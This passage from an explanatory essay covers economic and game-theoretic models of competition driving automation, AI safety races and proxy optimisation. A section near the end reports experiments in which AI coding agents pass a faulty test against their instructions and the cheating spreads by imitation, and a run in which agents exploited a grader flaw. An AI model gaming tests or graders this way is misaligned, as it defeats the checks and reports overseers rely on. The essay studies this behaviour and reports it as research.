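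AI may also produce more per task than a worker. Each firm then hopes to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, but since they all do the same, none of them does. Automation rises even though the level that would be best for the firms jointly has not changed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. They acknowledge that lower prices would let people buy more with the same money, a benefit that their welfare measure does not include.

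In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht puts much more weight on prices. He was answering an earlier scenario in which layoffs feed on themselves without any natural brake. He replied that prices are the brake, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. This is also a fair challenge to the layoff model, whose basic version fixes each firm's output, so a lower price cannot increase sales.

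### Why a tax works where agreements fail

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the model to compare policies. A tax on each automated task can make the firm pay for the demand it takes from its rivals, if the rate is

$$\tau^* = \ell\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

For the seven firms above, that is 30 per task, which cuts the saving from 70 to 40. Each firm still bears 5 of the lost demand itself, so automation stops at 35%, the level the firms would have chosen together.

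The same rule works in the adoption game. With five firms and harm of 10, the tax would be 8, and a firm that would have gained 1 by deploying would instead lose 7. If the harm were only 2, the tax would be 1.6 and every firm would still deploy, as it should, since each firm's gain of 3 exceeds the harm of 2. Where firms also hope to take market share from one another, the tax has to be higher to offset that motive too.

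A tax on capital income doesn't change a firm's decision in the model, because it takes the same fraction of profit either way. If the government took half of every gain and refunded half of every loss, a firm in the five-firm game would still be better off deploying, though by 0.5 instead of 1. A universal basic income also leaves the decision unchanged, because it adds the same amount to demand however much firms automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that this result concerns one simple form of basic income and may not hold for every design.

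Retraining workers and giving them a share of profits both reduce the excess automation, because they return some of the lost spending to the industry. If displaced workers moved into jobs that paid more than their old ones, the externality would become positive, and competing firms would automate too little.

Voluntary agreements fail because each member gains by breaking them. Suppose three of the five firms in the adoption game agree to refrain and the other two deploy. Each member then gets −4 and each outsider −1. Both are better than the −7 each firm gets when all five deploy, but a member that leaves and deploys moves from −4 to −3. Rivals may not notice, since they can't easily observe how much of its work a firm has automated, whereas a tax authority can demand records. Repeated dealings or a binding contract might hold an agreement together, but the model has only one round and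 no contracts.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation can fully correct the problem. But they judge each policy solely by its effect on the lost demand, and they acknowledge that a full comparison would also have to consider factors such as administrative burden and political feasibility.

The incentive in this model also applies to proxy-optimising systems wherever firms share the harm. The remedy, a tax on automation, is harder to apply to them. A government can estimate lost demand from wages, spending and re-employment, but organisations often adopt a proxy because they cannot measure what it leaves out, so nobody would know what rate to set. The tax would also fall equally on a system that served its users well and one that manipulated them. Even for layoffs, the model still lacks its main evidence, which would be profits that fall during mass layoffs. Hemenway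 Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the scale needed to produce that effect.

### When the gain depends on what others do

In both games so far, a firm gains the same advantage from deploying however many others do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a service firm uses AI either to assist its staff or to replace them. Firms that keep their staff earn more from each additional customer, because people customise the work, check it and take responsibility for it, but these firms must pay wages even when business is slow.

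Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm that keeps its staff pays 50 more in wages than one that replaces them, and earns an extra 0.5 for each unit of local demand. If every firm keeps its staff, their wages bring local demand to 120, so each firm earns an extra 60, which more than covers the wages. If every firm replaces its staff, demand falls to 80, and a firm that kept its staff would earn only 40 extra, less than it would spend on them. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. The tipping point is a demand of 100, which is reached when half the firms keep their staff.

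Firms that respond only to current profits will move towards the equilibrium on their side of the tipping point. Each side is therefore a basin of attraction, a set of starting points that lead to the same long-run state. Better automation shifts the tipping point, and once the tipping point passes the share of firms that still have staff, those firms replace their staff one after another, even if AI stops improving.

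Near the tipping point, a firm's decision also depends on its expectations. It may dismiss staff because it expects other firms to do so, while a firm with the same prospects may hire because it expects a recovery. Banerjee and Wang treat Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's dominant strategy as the special case in which wages add too little to demand to change any firm's decision. Automation also lowers wages, which makes staff cheaper to keep and narrows the range in which both outcomes are possible.

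The difference matters for lock-in. If deployment is dominant, a firm will deploy even when certain that all its rivals will hold back. In Banerjee and Wang's middle range, a firm with the same certainty would hold back too, and temporary support might be enough to move the whole market. Which game describes proxy-optimising systems depends on whether human judgement becomes more valuable to a firm when its rivals also keep it, and neither model can be used to determine this.

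### Competition for talented staff

Competition can also strengthen the pursuit of proxies inside a firm, even if its rivals suffer no harm. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer could respond to poor measurement by offering a weaker bonus. Bénabou and Tirole (2015), in *Bonus Culture*, examine how competition for talent affects that option.

In one model, workers divide their effort between a measured task, such as sales, and an unmeasured one, such as teamwork, which they do out of conscience or pride in the job. Some workers are more talented at the measured task, but employers can't tell which. A large bonus is worth more to someone who expects to earn it, so making the bonus a larger part of the pay attracts talented workers and puts off those who only claim to be talented. But a bonus large enough to sort workers well may also draw too much of their effort away from the unmeasured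 task.

Let $y^*$ be the best bonus for directing effort, $y_H$ the bonus that talented workers receive under perfect competition, and $w(y)$ the value a worker creates at bonus $y$, leaving talent aside. A unit of measured output is worth $B$, and a talented worker produces $\Delta\theta$ more units for the same effort. Employers then raise $y_H$ until

$$w(y^*) - w(y_H) = (B - y_H)\,\Delta\theta.$$

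The left side is the value lost because talented workers put too much effort into the measured task. The right side is how much a less talented worker would be overpaid if they posed as talented. The bonus has to rise until less talented workers no longer gain by posing.

The teaching example used earlier to illustrate Holmström and Milgrom's formula, in which the best bonus was 4, can be extended. Suppose that one teacher in five is talented and produces 2 more units of measured results for the same effort, and that the cost of effort rises with its square. Bénabou and Tirole's equations then give these results:

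| | Single employer | Perfect competition |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for talented teachers | 4 | 6.5 |
| Bonus for other teachers | 3.8 | 4 |
| Average loss per teacher | 0.04 | 1.4 |

A single employer sets the bonus in its ordinary contract too low. Talented teachers could always accept that contract, and they would earn more from it if the bonus were higher. The employer therefore keeps the bonus low so that it can pay talented teachers less.

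To model cases between these extremes, Bénabou and Tirole place workers along a line between two employers and vary the cost of reaching either one. As that cost falls, competition grows and the bonus for ordinary workers rises towards its best level. At one intermediate cost, every worker has the right bonus and total welfare is highest. If the cost falls further, the employers bid up the bonus for talented workers and welfare declines. Perfect competition would be efficient if workers had only the measured task, but in this model the higher bonus leads talented workers to neglect their other work.

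A cap on bonuses, set at the best level, solves the problem if employers can't evade it. If they compete instead with perks that sort workers less efficiently, the cap can make matters worse. In the model, a small tax on total pay always helps, but a confiscatory one does harm.

Bénabou and Tirole cite research in which the share of American jobs with performance pay rose from 38% in the 1970s to 45% in the 1990s. That fits their account, but it doesn't show that unmeasured work suffered. Their model doesn't include AI, but it is probably relevant to AI deployment through managers' pay. If competition for managers ties more of their pay to quarterly figures, they gain more personally by deploying a system that raises those figures.

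More competition does not always make the outcome worse. In the adoption game, the industry moves from restraint to universal deployment when a fourth firm enters, and a fifth makes no further difference. In the layoff model, each new competitor adds less to the excess than the one before. In Bénabou and Tirole's labour-market model, some competition is better than none. Merging firms would be a risky remedy in any case, because a monopolist has no reason to avoid harming outsiders.

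### Who bears the harm, what firms know and how many there are

The adoption game assumes that the firms bear all the harm and share it equally. If 8 of the 10 units of harm fell on customers or citizens instead, the industry would bear only 2. Even a monopolist would then deploy to gain 3, so the number of firms would make no difference. A firm might instead bear all the harm it causes. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds the erosion of workers' skills to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model and finds that this loss falls on the firm that automated. A well-run firm would take such a loss into account, though a manager who expects to leave before it shows might not.

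The game also assumes that firms know $g$ and $h$. Suppose three firms believe the harm is 6 when it is really 10. Each expects to bear 2, less than the 3 it gains, so all three deploy. They would not deploy if they knew the true harm, but five firms would. Better measurement of neglected goals could therefore prevent harm in an industry with few firms, but would not be enough by itself in an industry with more. Firms are likely to underestimate the harm from a proxy-optimising system, because the proxy and the true goal can rise together for some time before they diverge.

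Finally, the game assumes a fixed number of identical firms. In reality, profits attract new firms, and a fourth firm entering an industry of three would be enough to start deployment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find, however, that a firm that foresees the resulting fall in profits may not enter.

A firm's size can also affect whether it deploys. Suppose each system causes 10 units of harm, and one of five firms bears 40% of any harm while the others bear 15% each. Every firm gains 3 by deploying. The large firm would bear 4 units of the harm from its own system, so it does not deploy. Each small firm would bear only 1.5, so it deploys. The small firms end at −3 each, and the large firm ends at −16, although it caused none of the harm. If the gain from deploying were also proportional to size, and still averaged 3, the large firm would gain 6 and would deploy as well.

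## Race games and how people and AI models play them

In the simplest adoption game, a firm gains the same amount from deploying a proxy-optimising system whether it deploys first or last. Firms racing to develop a new technology have an extra reason to hurry, because the first to finish may take most of the reward. Game theorists have modelled such races for AI, and researchers have recently had people and language models play one of them. The players choose between speed and safety precautions, so applying the results to organisations that pursue proxies requires further assumptions.

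### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams that compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the system. The project succeeds with probability $s$, the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

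Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$, teams don't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ determines how much capability matters, and when it is small, even a weak team can win by taking risks.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same $s$. Each then wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $es$ more to it than seeing a rival win. But if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$ on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

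$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Adding teams therefore reduces safety, much as adding firms encouraged deployment in the adoption game. Here it does so because each team is less likely to win, and so expects to suffer less often from its own lack of precautions.

The result depends on what teams know about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak. If all capabilities are public, safety depends on the leader's margin $\Delta$ over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team must cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. It gains by doing so only if $s - \Delta$ exceeds $s(1-e)$, its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety is at most $\Delta/e$, which makes a close race dangerous.

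The table applies these formulas with $\mu = 2$ and shows the probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 42% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. This counts against the hope that openness between rivals will calm a race, although they note that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that would lower enmity.

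More teams can also make a race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, only weak teams cut precautions. A weak team seldom beats many rivals. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

### How long the race lasts

Teams in that model choose their level of safety once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race of many rounds in which teams can change that choice from round to round. In each round, two teams share an income of 4 in proportion to their speed. A safe team pays 1 for precautions and advances one step, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances 1.5 steps. The first team to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A team that is unsafe in every round has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and a team that is unsafe in half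 the rounds has a probability of $p/2$. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team, which then loses its income for that round.

In a population of 100, the teams tend to copy others that earn more, which is a form of selection dynamics, rather than calculate an equilibrium. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat their opponent's previous move.

If the race takes 100 safe rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, so the income of 4 hardly matters. The table omits that income and shows a team's average payoff per round when $p$ is 60%.

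| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

An unsafe team with a safe rival reaches the prize in two-thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 150 a round, but the team has only a 40% chance of keeping it. A team earns more by being unsafe whether its rival is safe or unsafe, but two unsafe teams earn less than two safe ones, so a short race can be a prisoner's dilemma.

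Whether it is one depends on the risk. If unsafe teams move $v$ times as fast as safe ones, two safe teams do better than two unsafe teams when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}.$$

Selection favours safety only when safe teams earn more against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}.$$

At a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the teams do best if all of them are unsafe, and selection favours unsafe teams. Above 78%, selection favours safety, which is also best for the teams. Between the thresholds, the teams would do better if all were safe, but unsafe teams take over. With more competitors, this middle range widens until there is no range in which selection favours safety, because one unsafe team in a large group can beat the rest.

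In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so which strategy spreads depends on the regular income. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe teams would earn 2 each if nothing went wrong, but at a 60% risk their expected income is only 0.8, so safe strategies dominate. At some lower risks the dilemma reverses, and selection favours safety even though all the teams would earn more by moving fast. Han and colleagues therefore warn regulators to establish what kind of race they face before they restrain it.

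That advice depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the racers' average payoff, and when they model setbacks that spread, the setbacks reach only other racers. Customers and citizens don't appear in the model. At levels of risk where unsafe development is best for the racers, it could still be very bad for everyone else.

### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people recruited online played a short version of this game for money. Each participant represented a company competing against one opponent and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Safe development moved a player one step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. The player in front at the end won 100 points,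 or both players got 50 if they tied.

If both players chose safe, each earned 1.0 point for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2.0. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Leaving aside the final setback, players earned more when both chose unsafe than when both chose safe, so a single round was not a prisoner's dilemma.

At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe. The table uses Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas to show the expected payoff from a whole race for players who never changed their choice.

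| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe opponent | Safe against an unsafe opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe players once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, so the 10% group did not face a social dilemma. In every group, one player's setback took nothing from the opponent or from anyone outside the game, so the experiment can show how people gamble with their own earnings under competition, but not whether they would harm others to win.

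Fernández Domingos and Han's two main preregistered predictions were that people would choose unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, did not predict how they played. The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onwards.

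The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these results. Its members chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for participants' characteristics. The 10% group also had a larger share of participants from South Africa, at 69% compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups.

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% may have made so little difference partly because the rules made a little unsafe play attractive at either level. Against an opponent who is always safe, one unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who makes that one move runs a risk of under 7% and can expect about 103 points, compared with 59 from a tie. With a maximum of 90%, the expected total is still about 99.

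The remaining findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that the odds of a participant choosing unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just done so. Differences between pairs may explain part of this. The link was weaker and not quite statistically significant in the type of regression planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline.

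The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a participant was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the participant's first move. After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being ahead changes sign. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and don't show what causes a player's next choice.

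Retaliation is a plausible explanation, since people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas also tend to copy their opponents. If that is right, a race could become unsafe even though few players like risk, but it could also become safer if enough of them held back at the start.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, with copies of the same model playing each other. They compared the first five rounds with the human data.

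| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

These averages don't show how the models played. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its overall rate implies that it also chose safe at 60%. Of the policies in the earlier table, this one earns the pair the most in total. GPT-5-nano mostly chose safe whatever the risk. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but more than half of its games fitted none of the eleven common patterns of play the researchers identified. People used all eleven patterns, while both Claude models kept almost entirely to two.

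With strong selection, an evolutionary model of the game predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, but people's choices barely changed between 60% and 90%. To fit the human data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to weaken selection and add much more random variation. The model may describe the long-run effect of pressure, but it predicted individual races poorly.

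When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks instead of averse to them, the models' share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Whoever writes the instructions could matter more than the structure of the race. The number of competitors made no consistent difference. GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, although the prompts and payoffs also changed with the number of players.

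It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They regard all their findings as exploratory.

### Cheating that spreads without a prize

Both race games label one choice unsafe and offer a prize for speed. A programming experiment is closer to the pursuit of a proxy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong and correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore improved its score by breaking the rules.

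Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of one another's work. When working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. A single sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests was also enough to start the cheating. After reading it, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not shown the sentence.

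Rejecting the cheats reduced later cheating less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record gave agents a working method as well as a sign of approval.

Vaid planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

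The agents had no prize to win and lost nothing if a teammate cheated, so the experiment shows imitation rather than racing. The result still matters for models with selection dynamics, which are based on the assumption that strategies spread by copying. It also suggests that a practice can spread before anyone has lost business to competitors who use it.

The habit did not always last. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if not. Claude Opus 5.5 did not pick up the habit, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, so the headline rates may be a poor guide to other models.

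The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. After they had solved 37 correctly, one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the trick had spread and the group had "solved" the other 34. According to DeepMind, some agents were reluctant at first but then adopted it "in response to competitive pressure". This was one run without a comparison group, so it can't show how much the pressure contributed.

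### From unsafe to proxy-optimising

Applying a race model to Clarke's question means reading "unsafe" as "deploys a proxy-optimising system". This first requires that such a system give its owner an advantage over rivals who keep human review, which is plausible in many industries. Anthropic expects institutions in which AI agents win on speed or cost to end up with no people in them, though this is a developer's forecast and not a measurement. A model trained to win audiences could give its owner a different kind of advantage.

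The reading also requires the harms to be similar. In the races, an unsafe team takes a known chance of a sudden disaster, which hits the team itself in Han and colleagues' basic version and the two experiments. A proxy-optimising system may instead do gradual damage, much of it to people outside the company, while its measured results improve. Han and colleagues' model could represent this with the private risk and the chance of detection set close to zero. Every team would then become unsafe, and the outcome would count as a success in the model because the teams would earn more. The model would need an additional term for the harm to outsiders, like $h$ in the adoption game, to classify the outcome as bad.

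These games also have nothing that would make a bad outcome permanent. A player who was unsafe in one round can be safe in the next without any extra penalty. A model of lock-in would have to add a penalty for switching back, to represent the difficulty of restoring human review.

Finally, a race needs a finishing line and a prize. Hospitals, schools and most companies compete for years without either, so they are more like Han and colleagues' long race, where safety often prevailed. But safety prevailed there because unsafe teams risked their own income, so that result offers little reassurance about harm that falls on others.

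Even for AI developers, the assumption of a single winner is doubtful. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticise existing models in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* for concentrating on arms races and winner-takes-all contests. They point out that open and proprietary AI models coexist and serve different customers, and that laboratories can share safety tests or agree to share exceptional profits. They also fault existing models for leaving out users, whose distrust after a scandal might make risky development less profitable. The criticism deserves attention because its first author, The Anh Han, helped to create the long-race model and both of the 2026 race experiments. The article does accept that AI development often gives the leaders a large advantage.

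Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows how much this assumption matters. With five teams, $\mu = 2$ and no knowledge of capabilities, the probability of disaster is 60% if losing teams place no value on a rival's success. If they value it three-quarters as much as winning, $e$ falls to 0.25 and every team chooses complete safety.

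## Whether competition favours those who pursue the proxy

Most of the models so far explain why a firm or team would choose to pursue a proxy or cut precautions. An industry can also drift towards a proxy without anyone choosing it, because organisations that score well survive and others copy them. How far it drifts depends on what competitors care about besides the score and how their rivals respond.

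### Selection without intent

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled this process in academic research, where the number of publications stands in for the quality of the work. Laboratories with less rigorous methods publish more, so their methods spread to more new laboratories. Under most plausible conditions rigour declines, although no scientist in the model changes methods in response to incentives. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed 60 years of behavioural research and found that statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, had not improved despite repeated warnings. Selection would explain this, but the cost of larger samples might too.

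According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, the process needs only a bottleneck in hiring or promotion and a measure of success that people can exploit. Many professions meet both conditions. But the scientists in Smaldino and McElreath's model have no wish to do good research, which may make the model's prediction too pessimistic.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) added that wish to the model and extended it to any contest that ranks competitors by a proxy.

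### Agents who also care about the goal

In Braganza's model, 100 agents compete repeatedly. Each has a practice, meaning a learned way of working, which the model represents as a direction. An angle of 0° points straight at the proxy, and the real goal lies at an angle $\gamma$ from it. An agent with practice angle $\theta$ who puts in effort $e$ produces

$$V_{\text{proxy}} = e\cos\theta, \qquad V_{\text{goal}} = e\cos(\gamma-\theta).$$

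If $\gamma$ is 45°, a unit of effort aimed entirely at the proxy produces 0.71 units of the goal. At 90° it produces none, and beyond 90° it sets the goal back.

Agents choose their effort $e$ by weighing three things. They value their contribution to the goal, with weight $g$. They want to beat a survival threshold, and falling short of it hurts them 2.25 times as much as clearing it by the same margin pleases them. They also dislike effort, by an amount $e^2/t$ that is smaller for agents with more talent $t$. The intensity of competition, $c$, is the share of agents below the threshold, so at $c = 0.9$ only the top tenth clear it.

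After each round, some of the losers drop out. A new agent replaces each of them and copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a small random error, but does not inherit the winner's talent.

| Setting | Main value | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 100 | 10–500 |
| Angle between proxy and goal, $\gamma$ | 45° | 0–180° |
| Weight on the goal, $g$ | 0 or 1 | 0–10 |
| Share of losers, $c$ | 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.1–0.9 |
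| Chance that a loser drops out in a round | 10% | 0.1–100% |
| Typical copying error | 2° | 0–30° |
| Talent (mean 10), standard deviation | 1 | 0–6 |

Practices start evenly spread between the proxy and the goal, with an average angle of 22.5°. Braganza first ran the model for 100 rounds with $g$ set to zero. The average practice moved towards the proxy, and it moved faster when competition was more intense. Output was highest at $c \approx 0.6$, because milder competition gave agents less reason to work and fiercer competition led those far below the threshold to give up. Agents whose practices favoured the goal tended to give up first, even when they were talented.

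When $\gamma$ was 90°, proxy output still peaked at $c \approx 0.6$, but performance on the goal peaked under much milder competition, so someone who set the level of competition by proxy output alone would have set it far too high.

Braganza then set $g$ to 1 and ran the model for 10,000 rounds. Practices again moved towards the proxy but stopped short of it. They settled at a similar angle at every level of competition, and more intense competition only made them settle sooner. In the long run, the best level of competition was about 0.2.

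### Why the drift stops short

A simplified version of the model, which is not Braganza's, can be solved by hand and suggests an explanation. Leave out the threshold, and suppose that an extra unit of proxy output is always worth 1 to an agent. The agent then chooses the effort

$$e = \frac{t}{2}\left[\cos\theta + g\cos(\gamma-\theta)\right].$$

With $t = 10$, $g = 1$ and $\gamma = 45°$, this gives:

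| Practice angle | Effort | Proxy output | Goal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

An agent at 0° puts all its effort into work that raises its score, but it finds the job less worthwhile and works less hard. An agent at 11.25° diverts some effort to the goal, but it works enough harder to more than make up for this, so it earns the highest score and selection favours its practice. If agents did not care about the goal at all, the highest score would be at 0° and practices would drift all the way there.

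Agents who could choose their own practice would pick an angle of 22.5°, which brings them the most satisfaction for their effort. That is twice the angle that selection favours. When Braganza let agents adjust their practices as well as their effort, the final angle also roughly doubled.

The competitors' own motivation therefore stops the drift. For a proxy-optimising system without that motivation, $g$ is zero. If its cost of effort were the same as people's, it would score only 5 and lose to them. In the simplified version, it beats the best-placed people once its cost for a given effort is less than about 56% of theirs. At that point it produces 6.3 units of the goal, compared with their 7.5. If its cost falls below about 47% of theirs, it produces more of the goal than they did, because at 45° even work aimed purely at the proxy produces some of the goal. At 90° it would produce none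 of the goal, however low its cost of effort.

The harm from replacing motivated people therefore depends on the angle between proxy and goal, which nobody has measured for the industries in question. Braganza expects the angle to be closer to 90° than to 0° in complex social systems, because they offer more ways to exploit a measure, but this is a conjecture, not a result of the model.

### How robust the result is, and what Braganza means by lock-in

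Braganza varied one setting at a time, then repeated this from other starting values in more than 100 additional runs. The final angle depended almost entirely on $\gamma$ and $g$. The intensity of competition and the rate at which losers dropped out determined how quickly practices reached that angle. The number of agents and the spread of talent mostly changed how much the results varied.

The long-run result also held under a different rule for choosing winners and losers, and when agents cared only about whether they won, not by how much. The preprint *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) reports that letting each agent see only 9 or 22 neighbours changed little except the variability. The finding that moderate competition is best is less secure. It disappeared when Braganza combined a linear payoff for competitive standing with the alternative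 selection rule, because agents that were far behind no longer gave up.

Braganza calls the final state "lock-in" because it is stable even though every agent values the goal and knows how little the prevailing practices contribute to it. An agent who moved further towards the goal would be more likely to drop out. These agents are in a similar position to Clarke's police chief, who sees what is wrong with the algorithm but would lose too much by giving it up.

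But the model includes no penalty for leaving the equilibrium. If someone improved the proxy, or if agents came to care more about the goal, the same selection process would move practices back towards the goal. The agents also have no way to coordinate a change. Braganza describes a stable equilibrium that its members dislike, which is weaker than one that would be too harmful to leave.

Braganza argues that improving the proxy might be hard because the people who set the criteria for success often succeeded under the old ones. A senior scientist with a long list of publications, for example, has little reason to argue that publications should count for less. This could turn a reversible equilibrium into a lasting one, but the argument is not part of the model, in which $\gamma$ never changes.

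Competition may correct bad proxies inside firms while leaving uncorrected the proxy that the firms share, such as profit. A company that pays its staff for the wrong things loses money, and better-run rivals may displace it, but a market or academic system that rewards the wrong things usually has no rival to displace it.

### When a distorted objective earns more

Even within a market, selection may not produce firms that simply maximise profit. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that it would, since firms that behave differently should lose out to more profitable ones. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed that this reasoning fails in almost every game where rivals can see an actor's objective. Some distortion of that objective changes how rivals behave, and the actor gains more from their response than it loses by pursuing the distorted objective.

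Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, had worked out an example in which owners want profit but pay their managers partly for sales. Two firms make the same product, and each manager decides how much to produce. The manager maximises

$$\alpha \times \text{profit} + (1-\alpha)\times\text{sales revenue}.$$

Because sales revenue ignores costs, a manager with $\alpha$ below 1 behaves as though production were cheaper than it is. Take invented numbers: the price is 100 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. Fershtman and Judd's formulas then give these results:

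| | Both managers pursue profit | Only A's manager is also paid for sales | Both are also paid for sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on profit, A and B | 1, 1 | 0.625, 1 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| Output, A and B | 20, 20 | 30, 15 | 24, 24 |
| Price | 60 | 55 | 52 |
| Profit, A and B | 400, 400 | 450, 225 | 288, 288 |

In the middle column, A's manager treats the unit cost as 25 and expands production. B's manager knows this, expects a lower price and cuts back, which leaves A with more profit than before. B's owner has the same incentive, and when both owners act on it, both earn less than if neither had. Buyers benefit from the lower price.

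The gain depends on B's response. If B's manager did not know about the new contract and kept producing 20 units, A's manager would produce 27.5 units and A would earn 344, less than the original 400.

### Why selection does not remove the distortion

Heifetz and colleagues generalise this example. Let $\tau$ measure how far A's objective departs from A's true payoff $\pi_A$, and let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the two actors' choices. A small distortion changes A's true payoff at the rate

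$$\frac{d\pi_A}{d\tau} = \frac{\partial \pi_A}{\partial x_A}\frac{dx_A}{d\tau} + \frac{\partial \pi_A}{\partial x_B}\frac{dx_B}{d\tau}.$$

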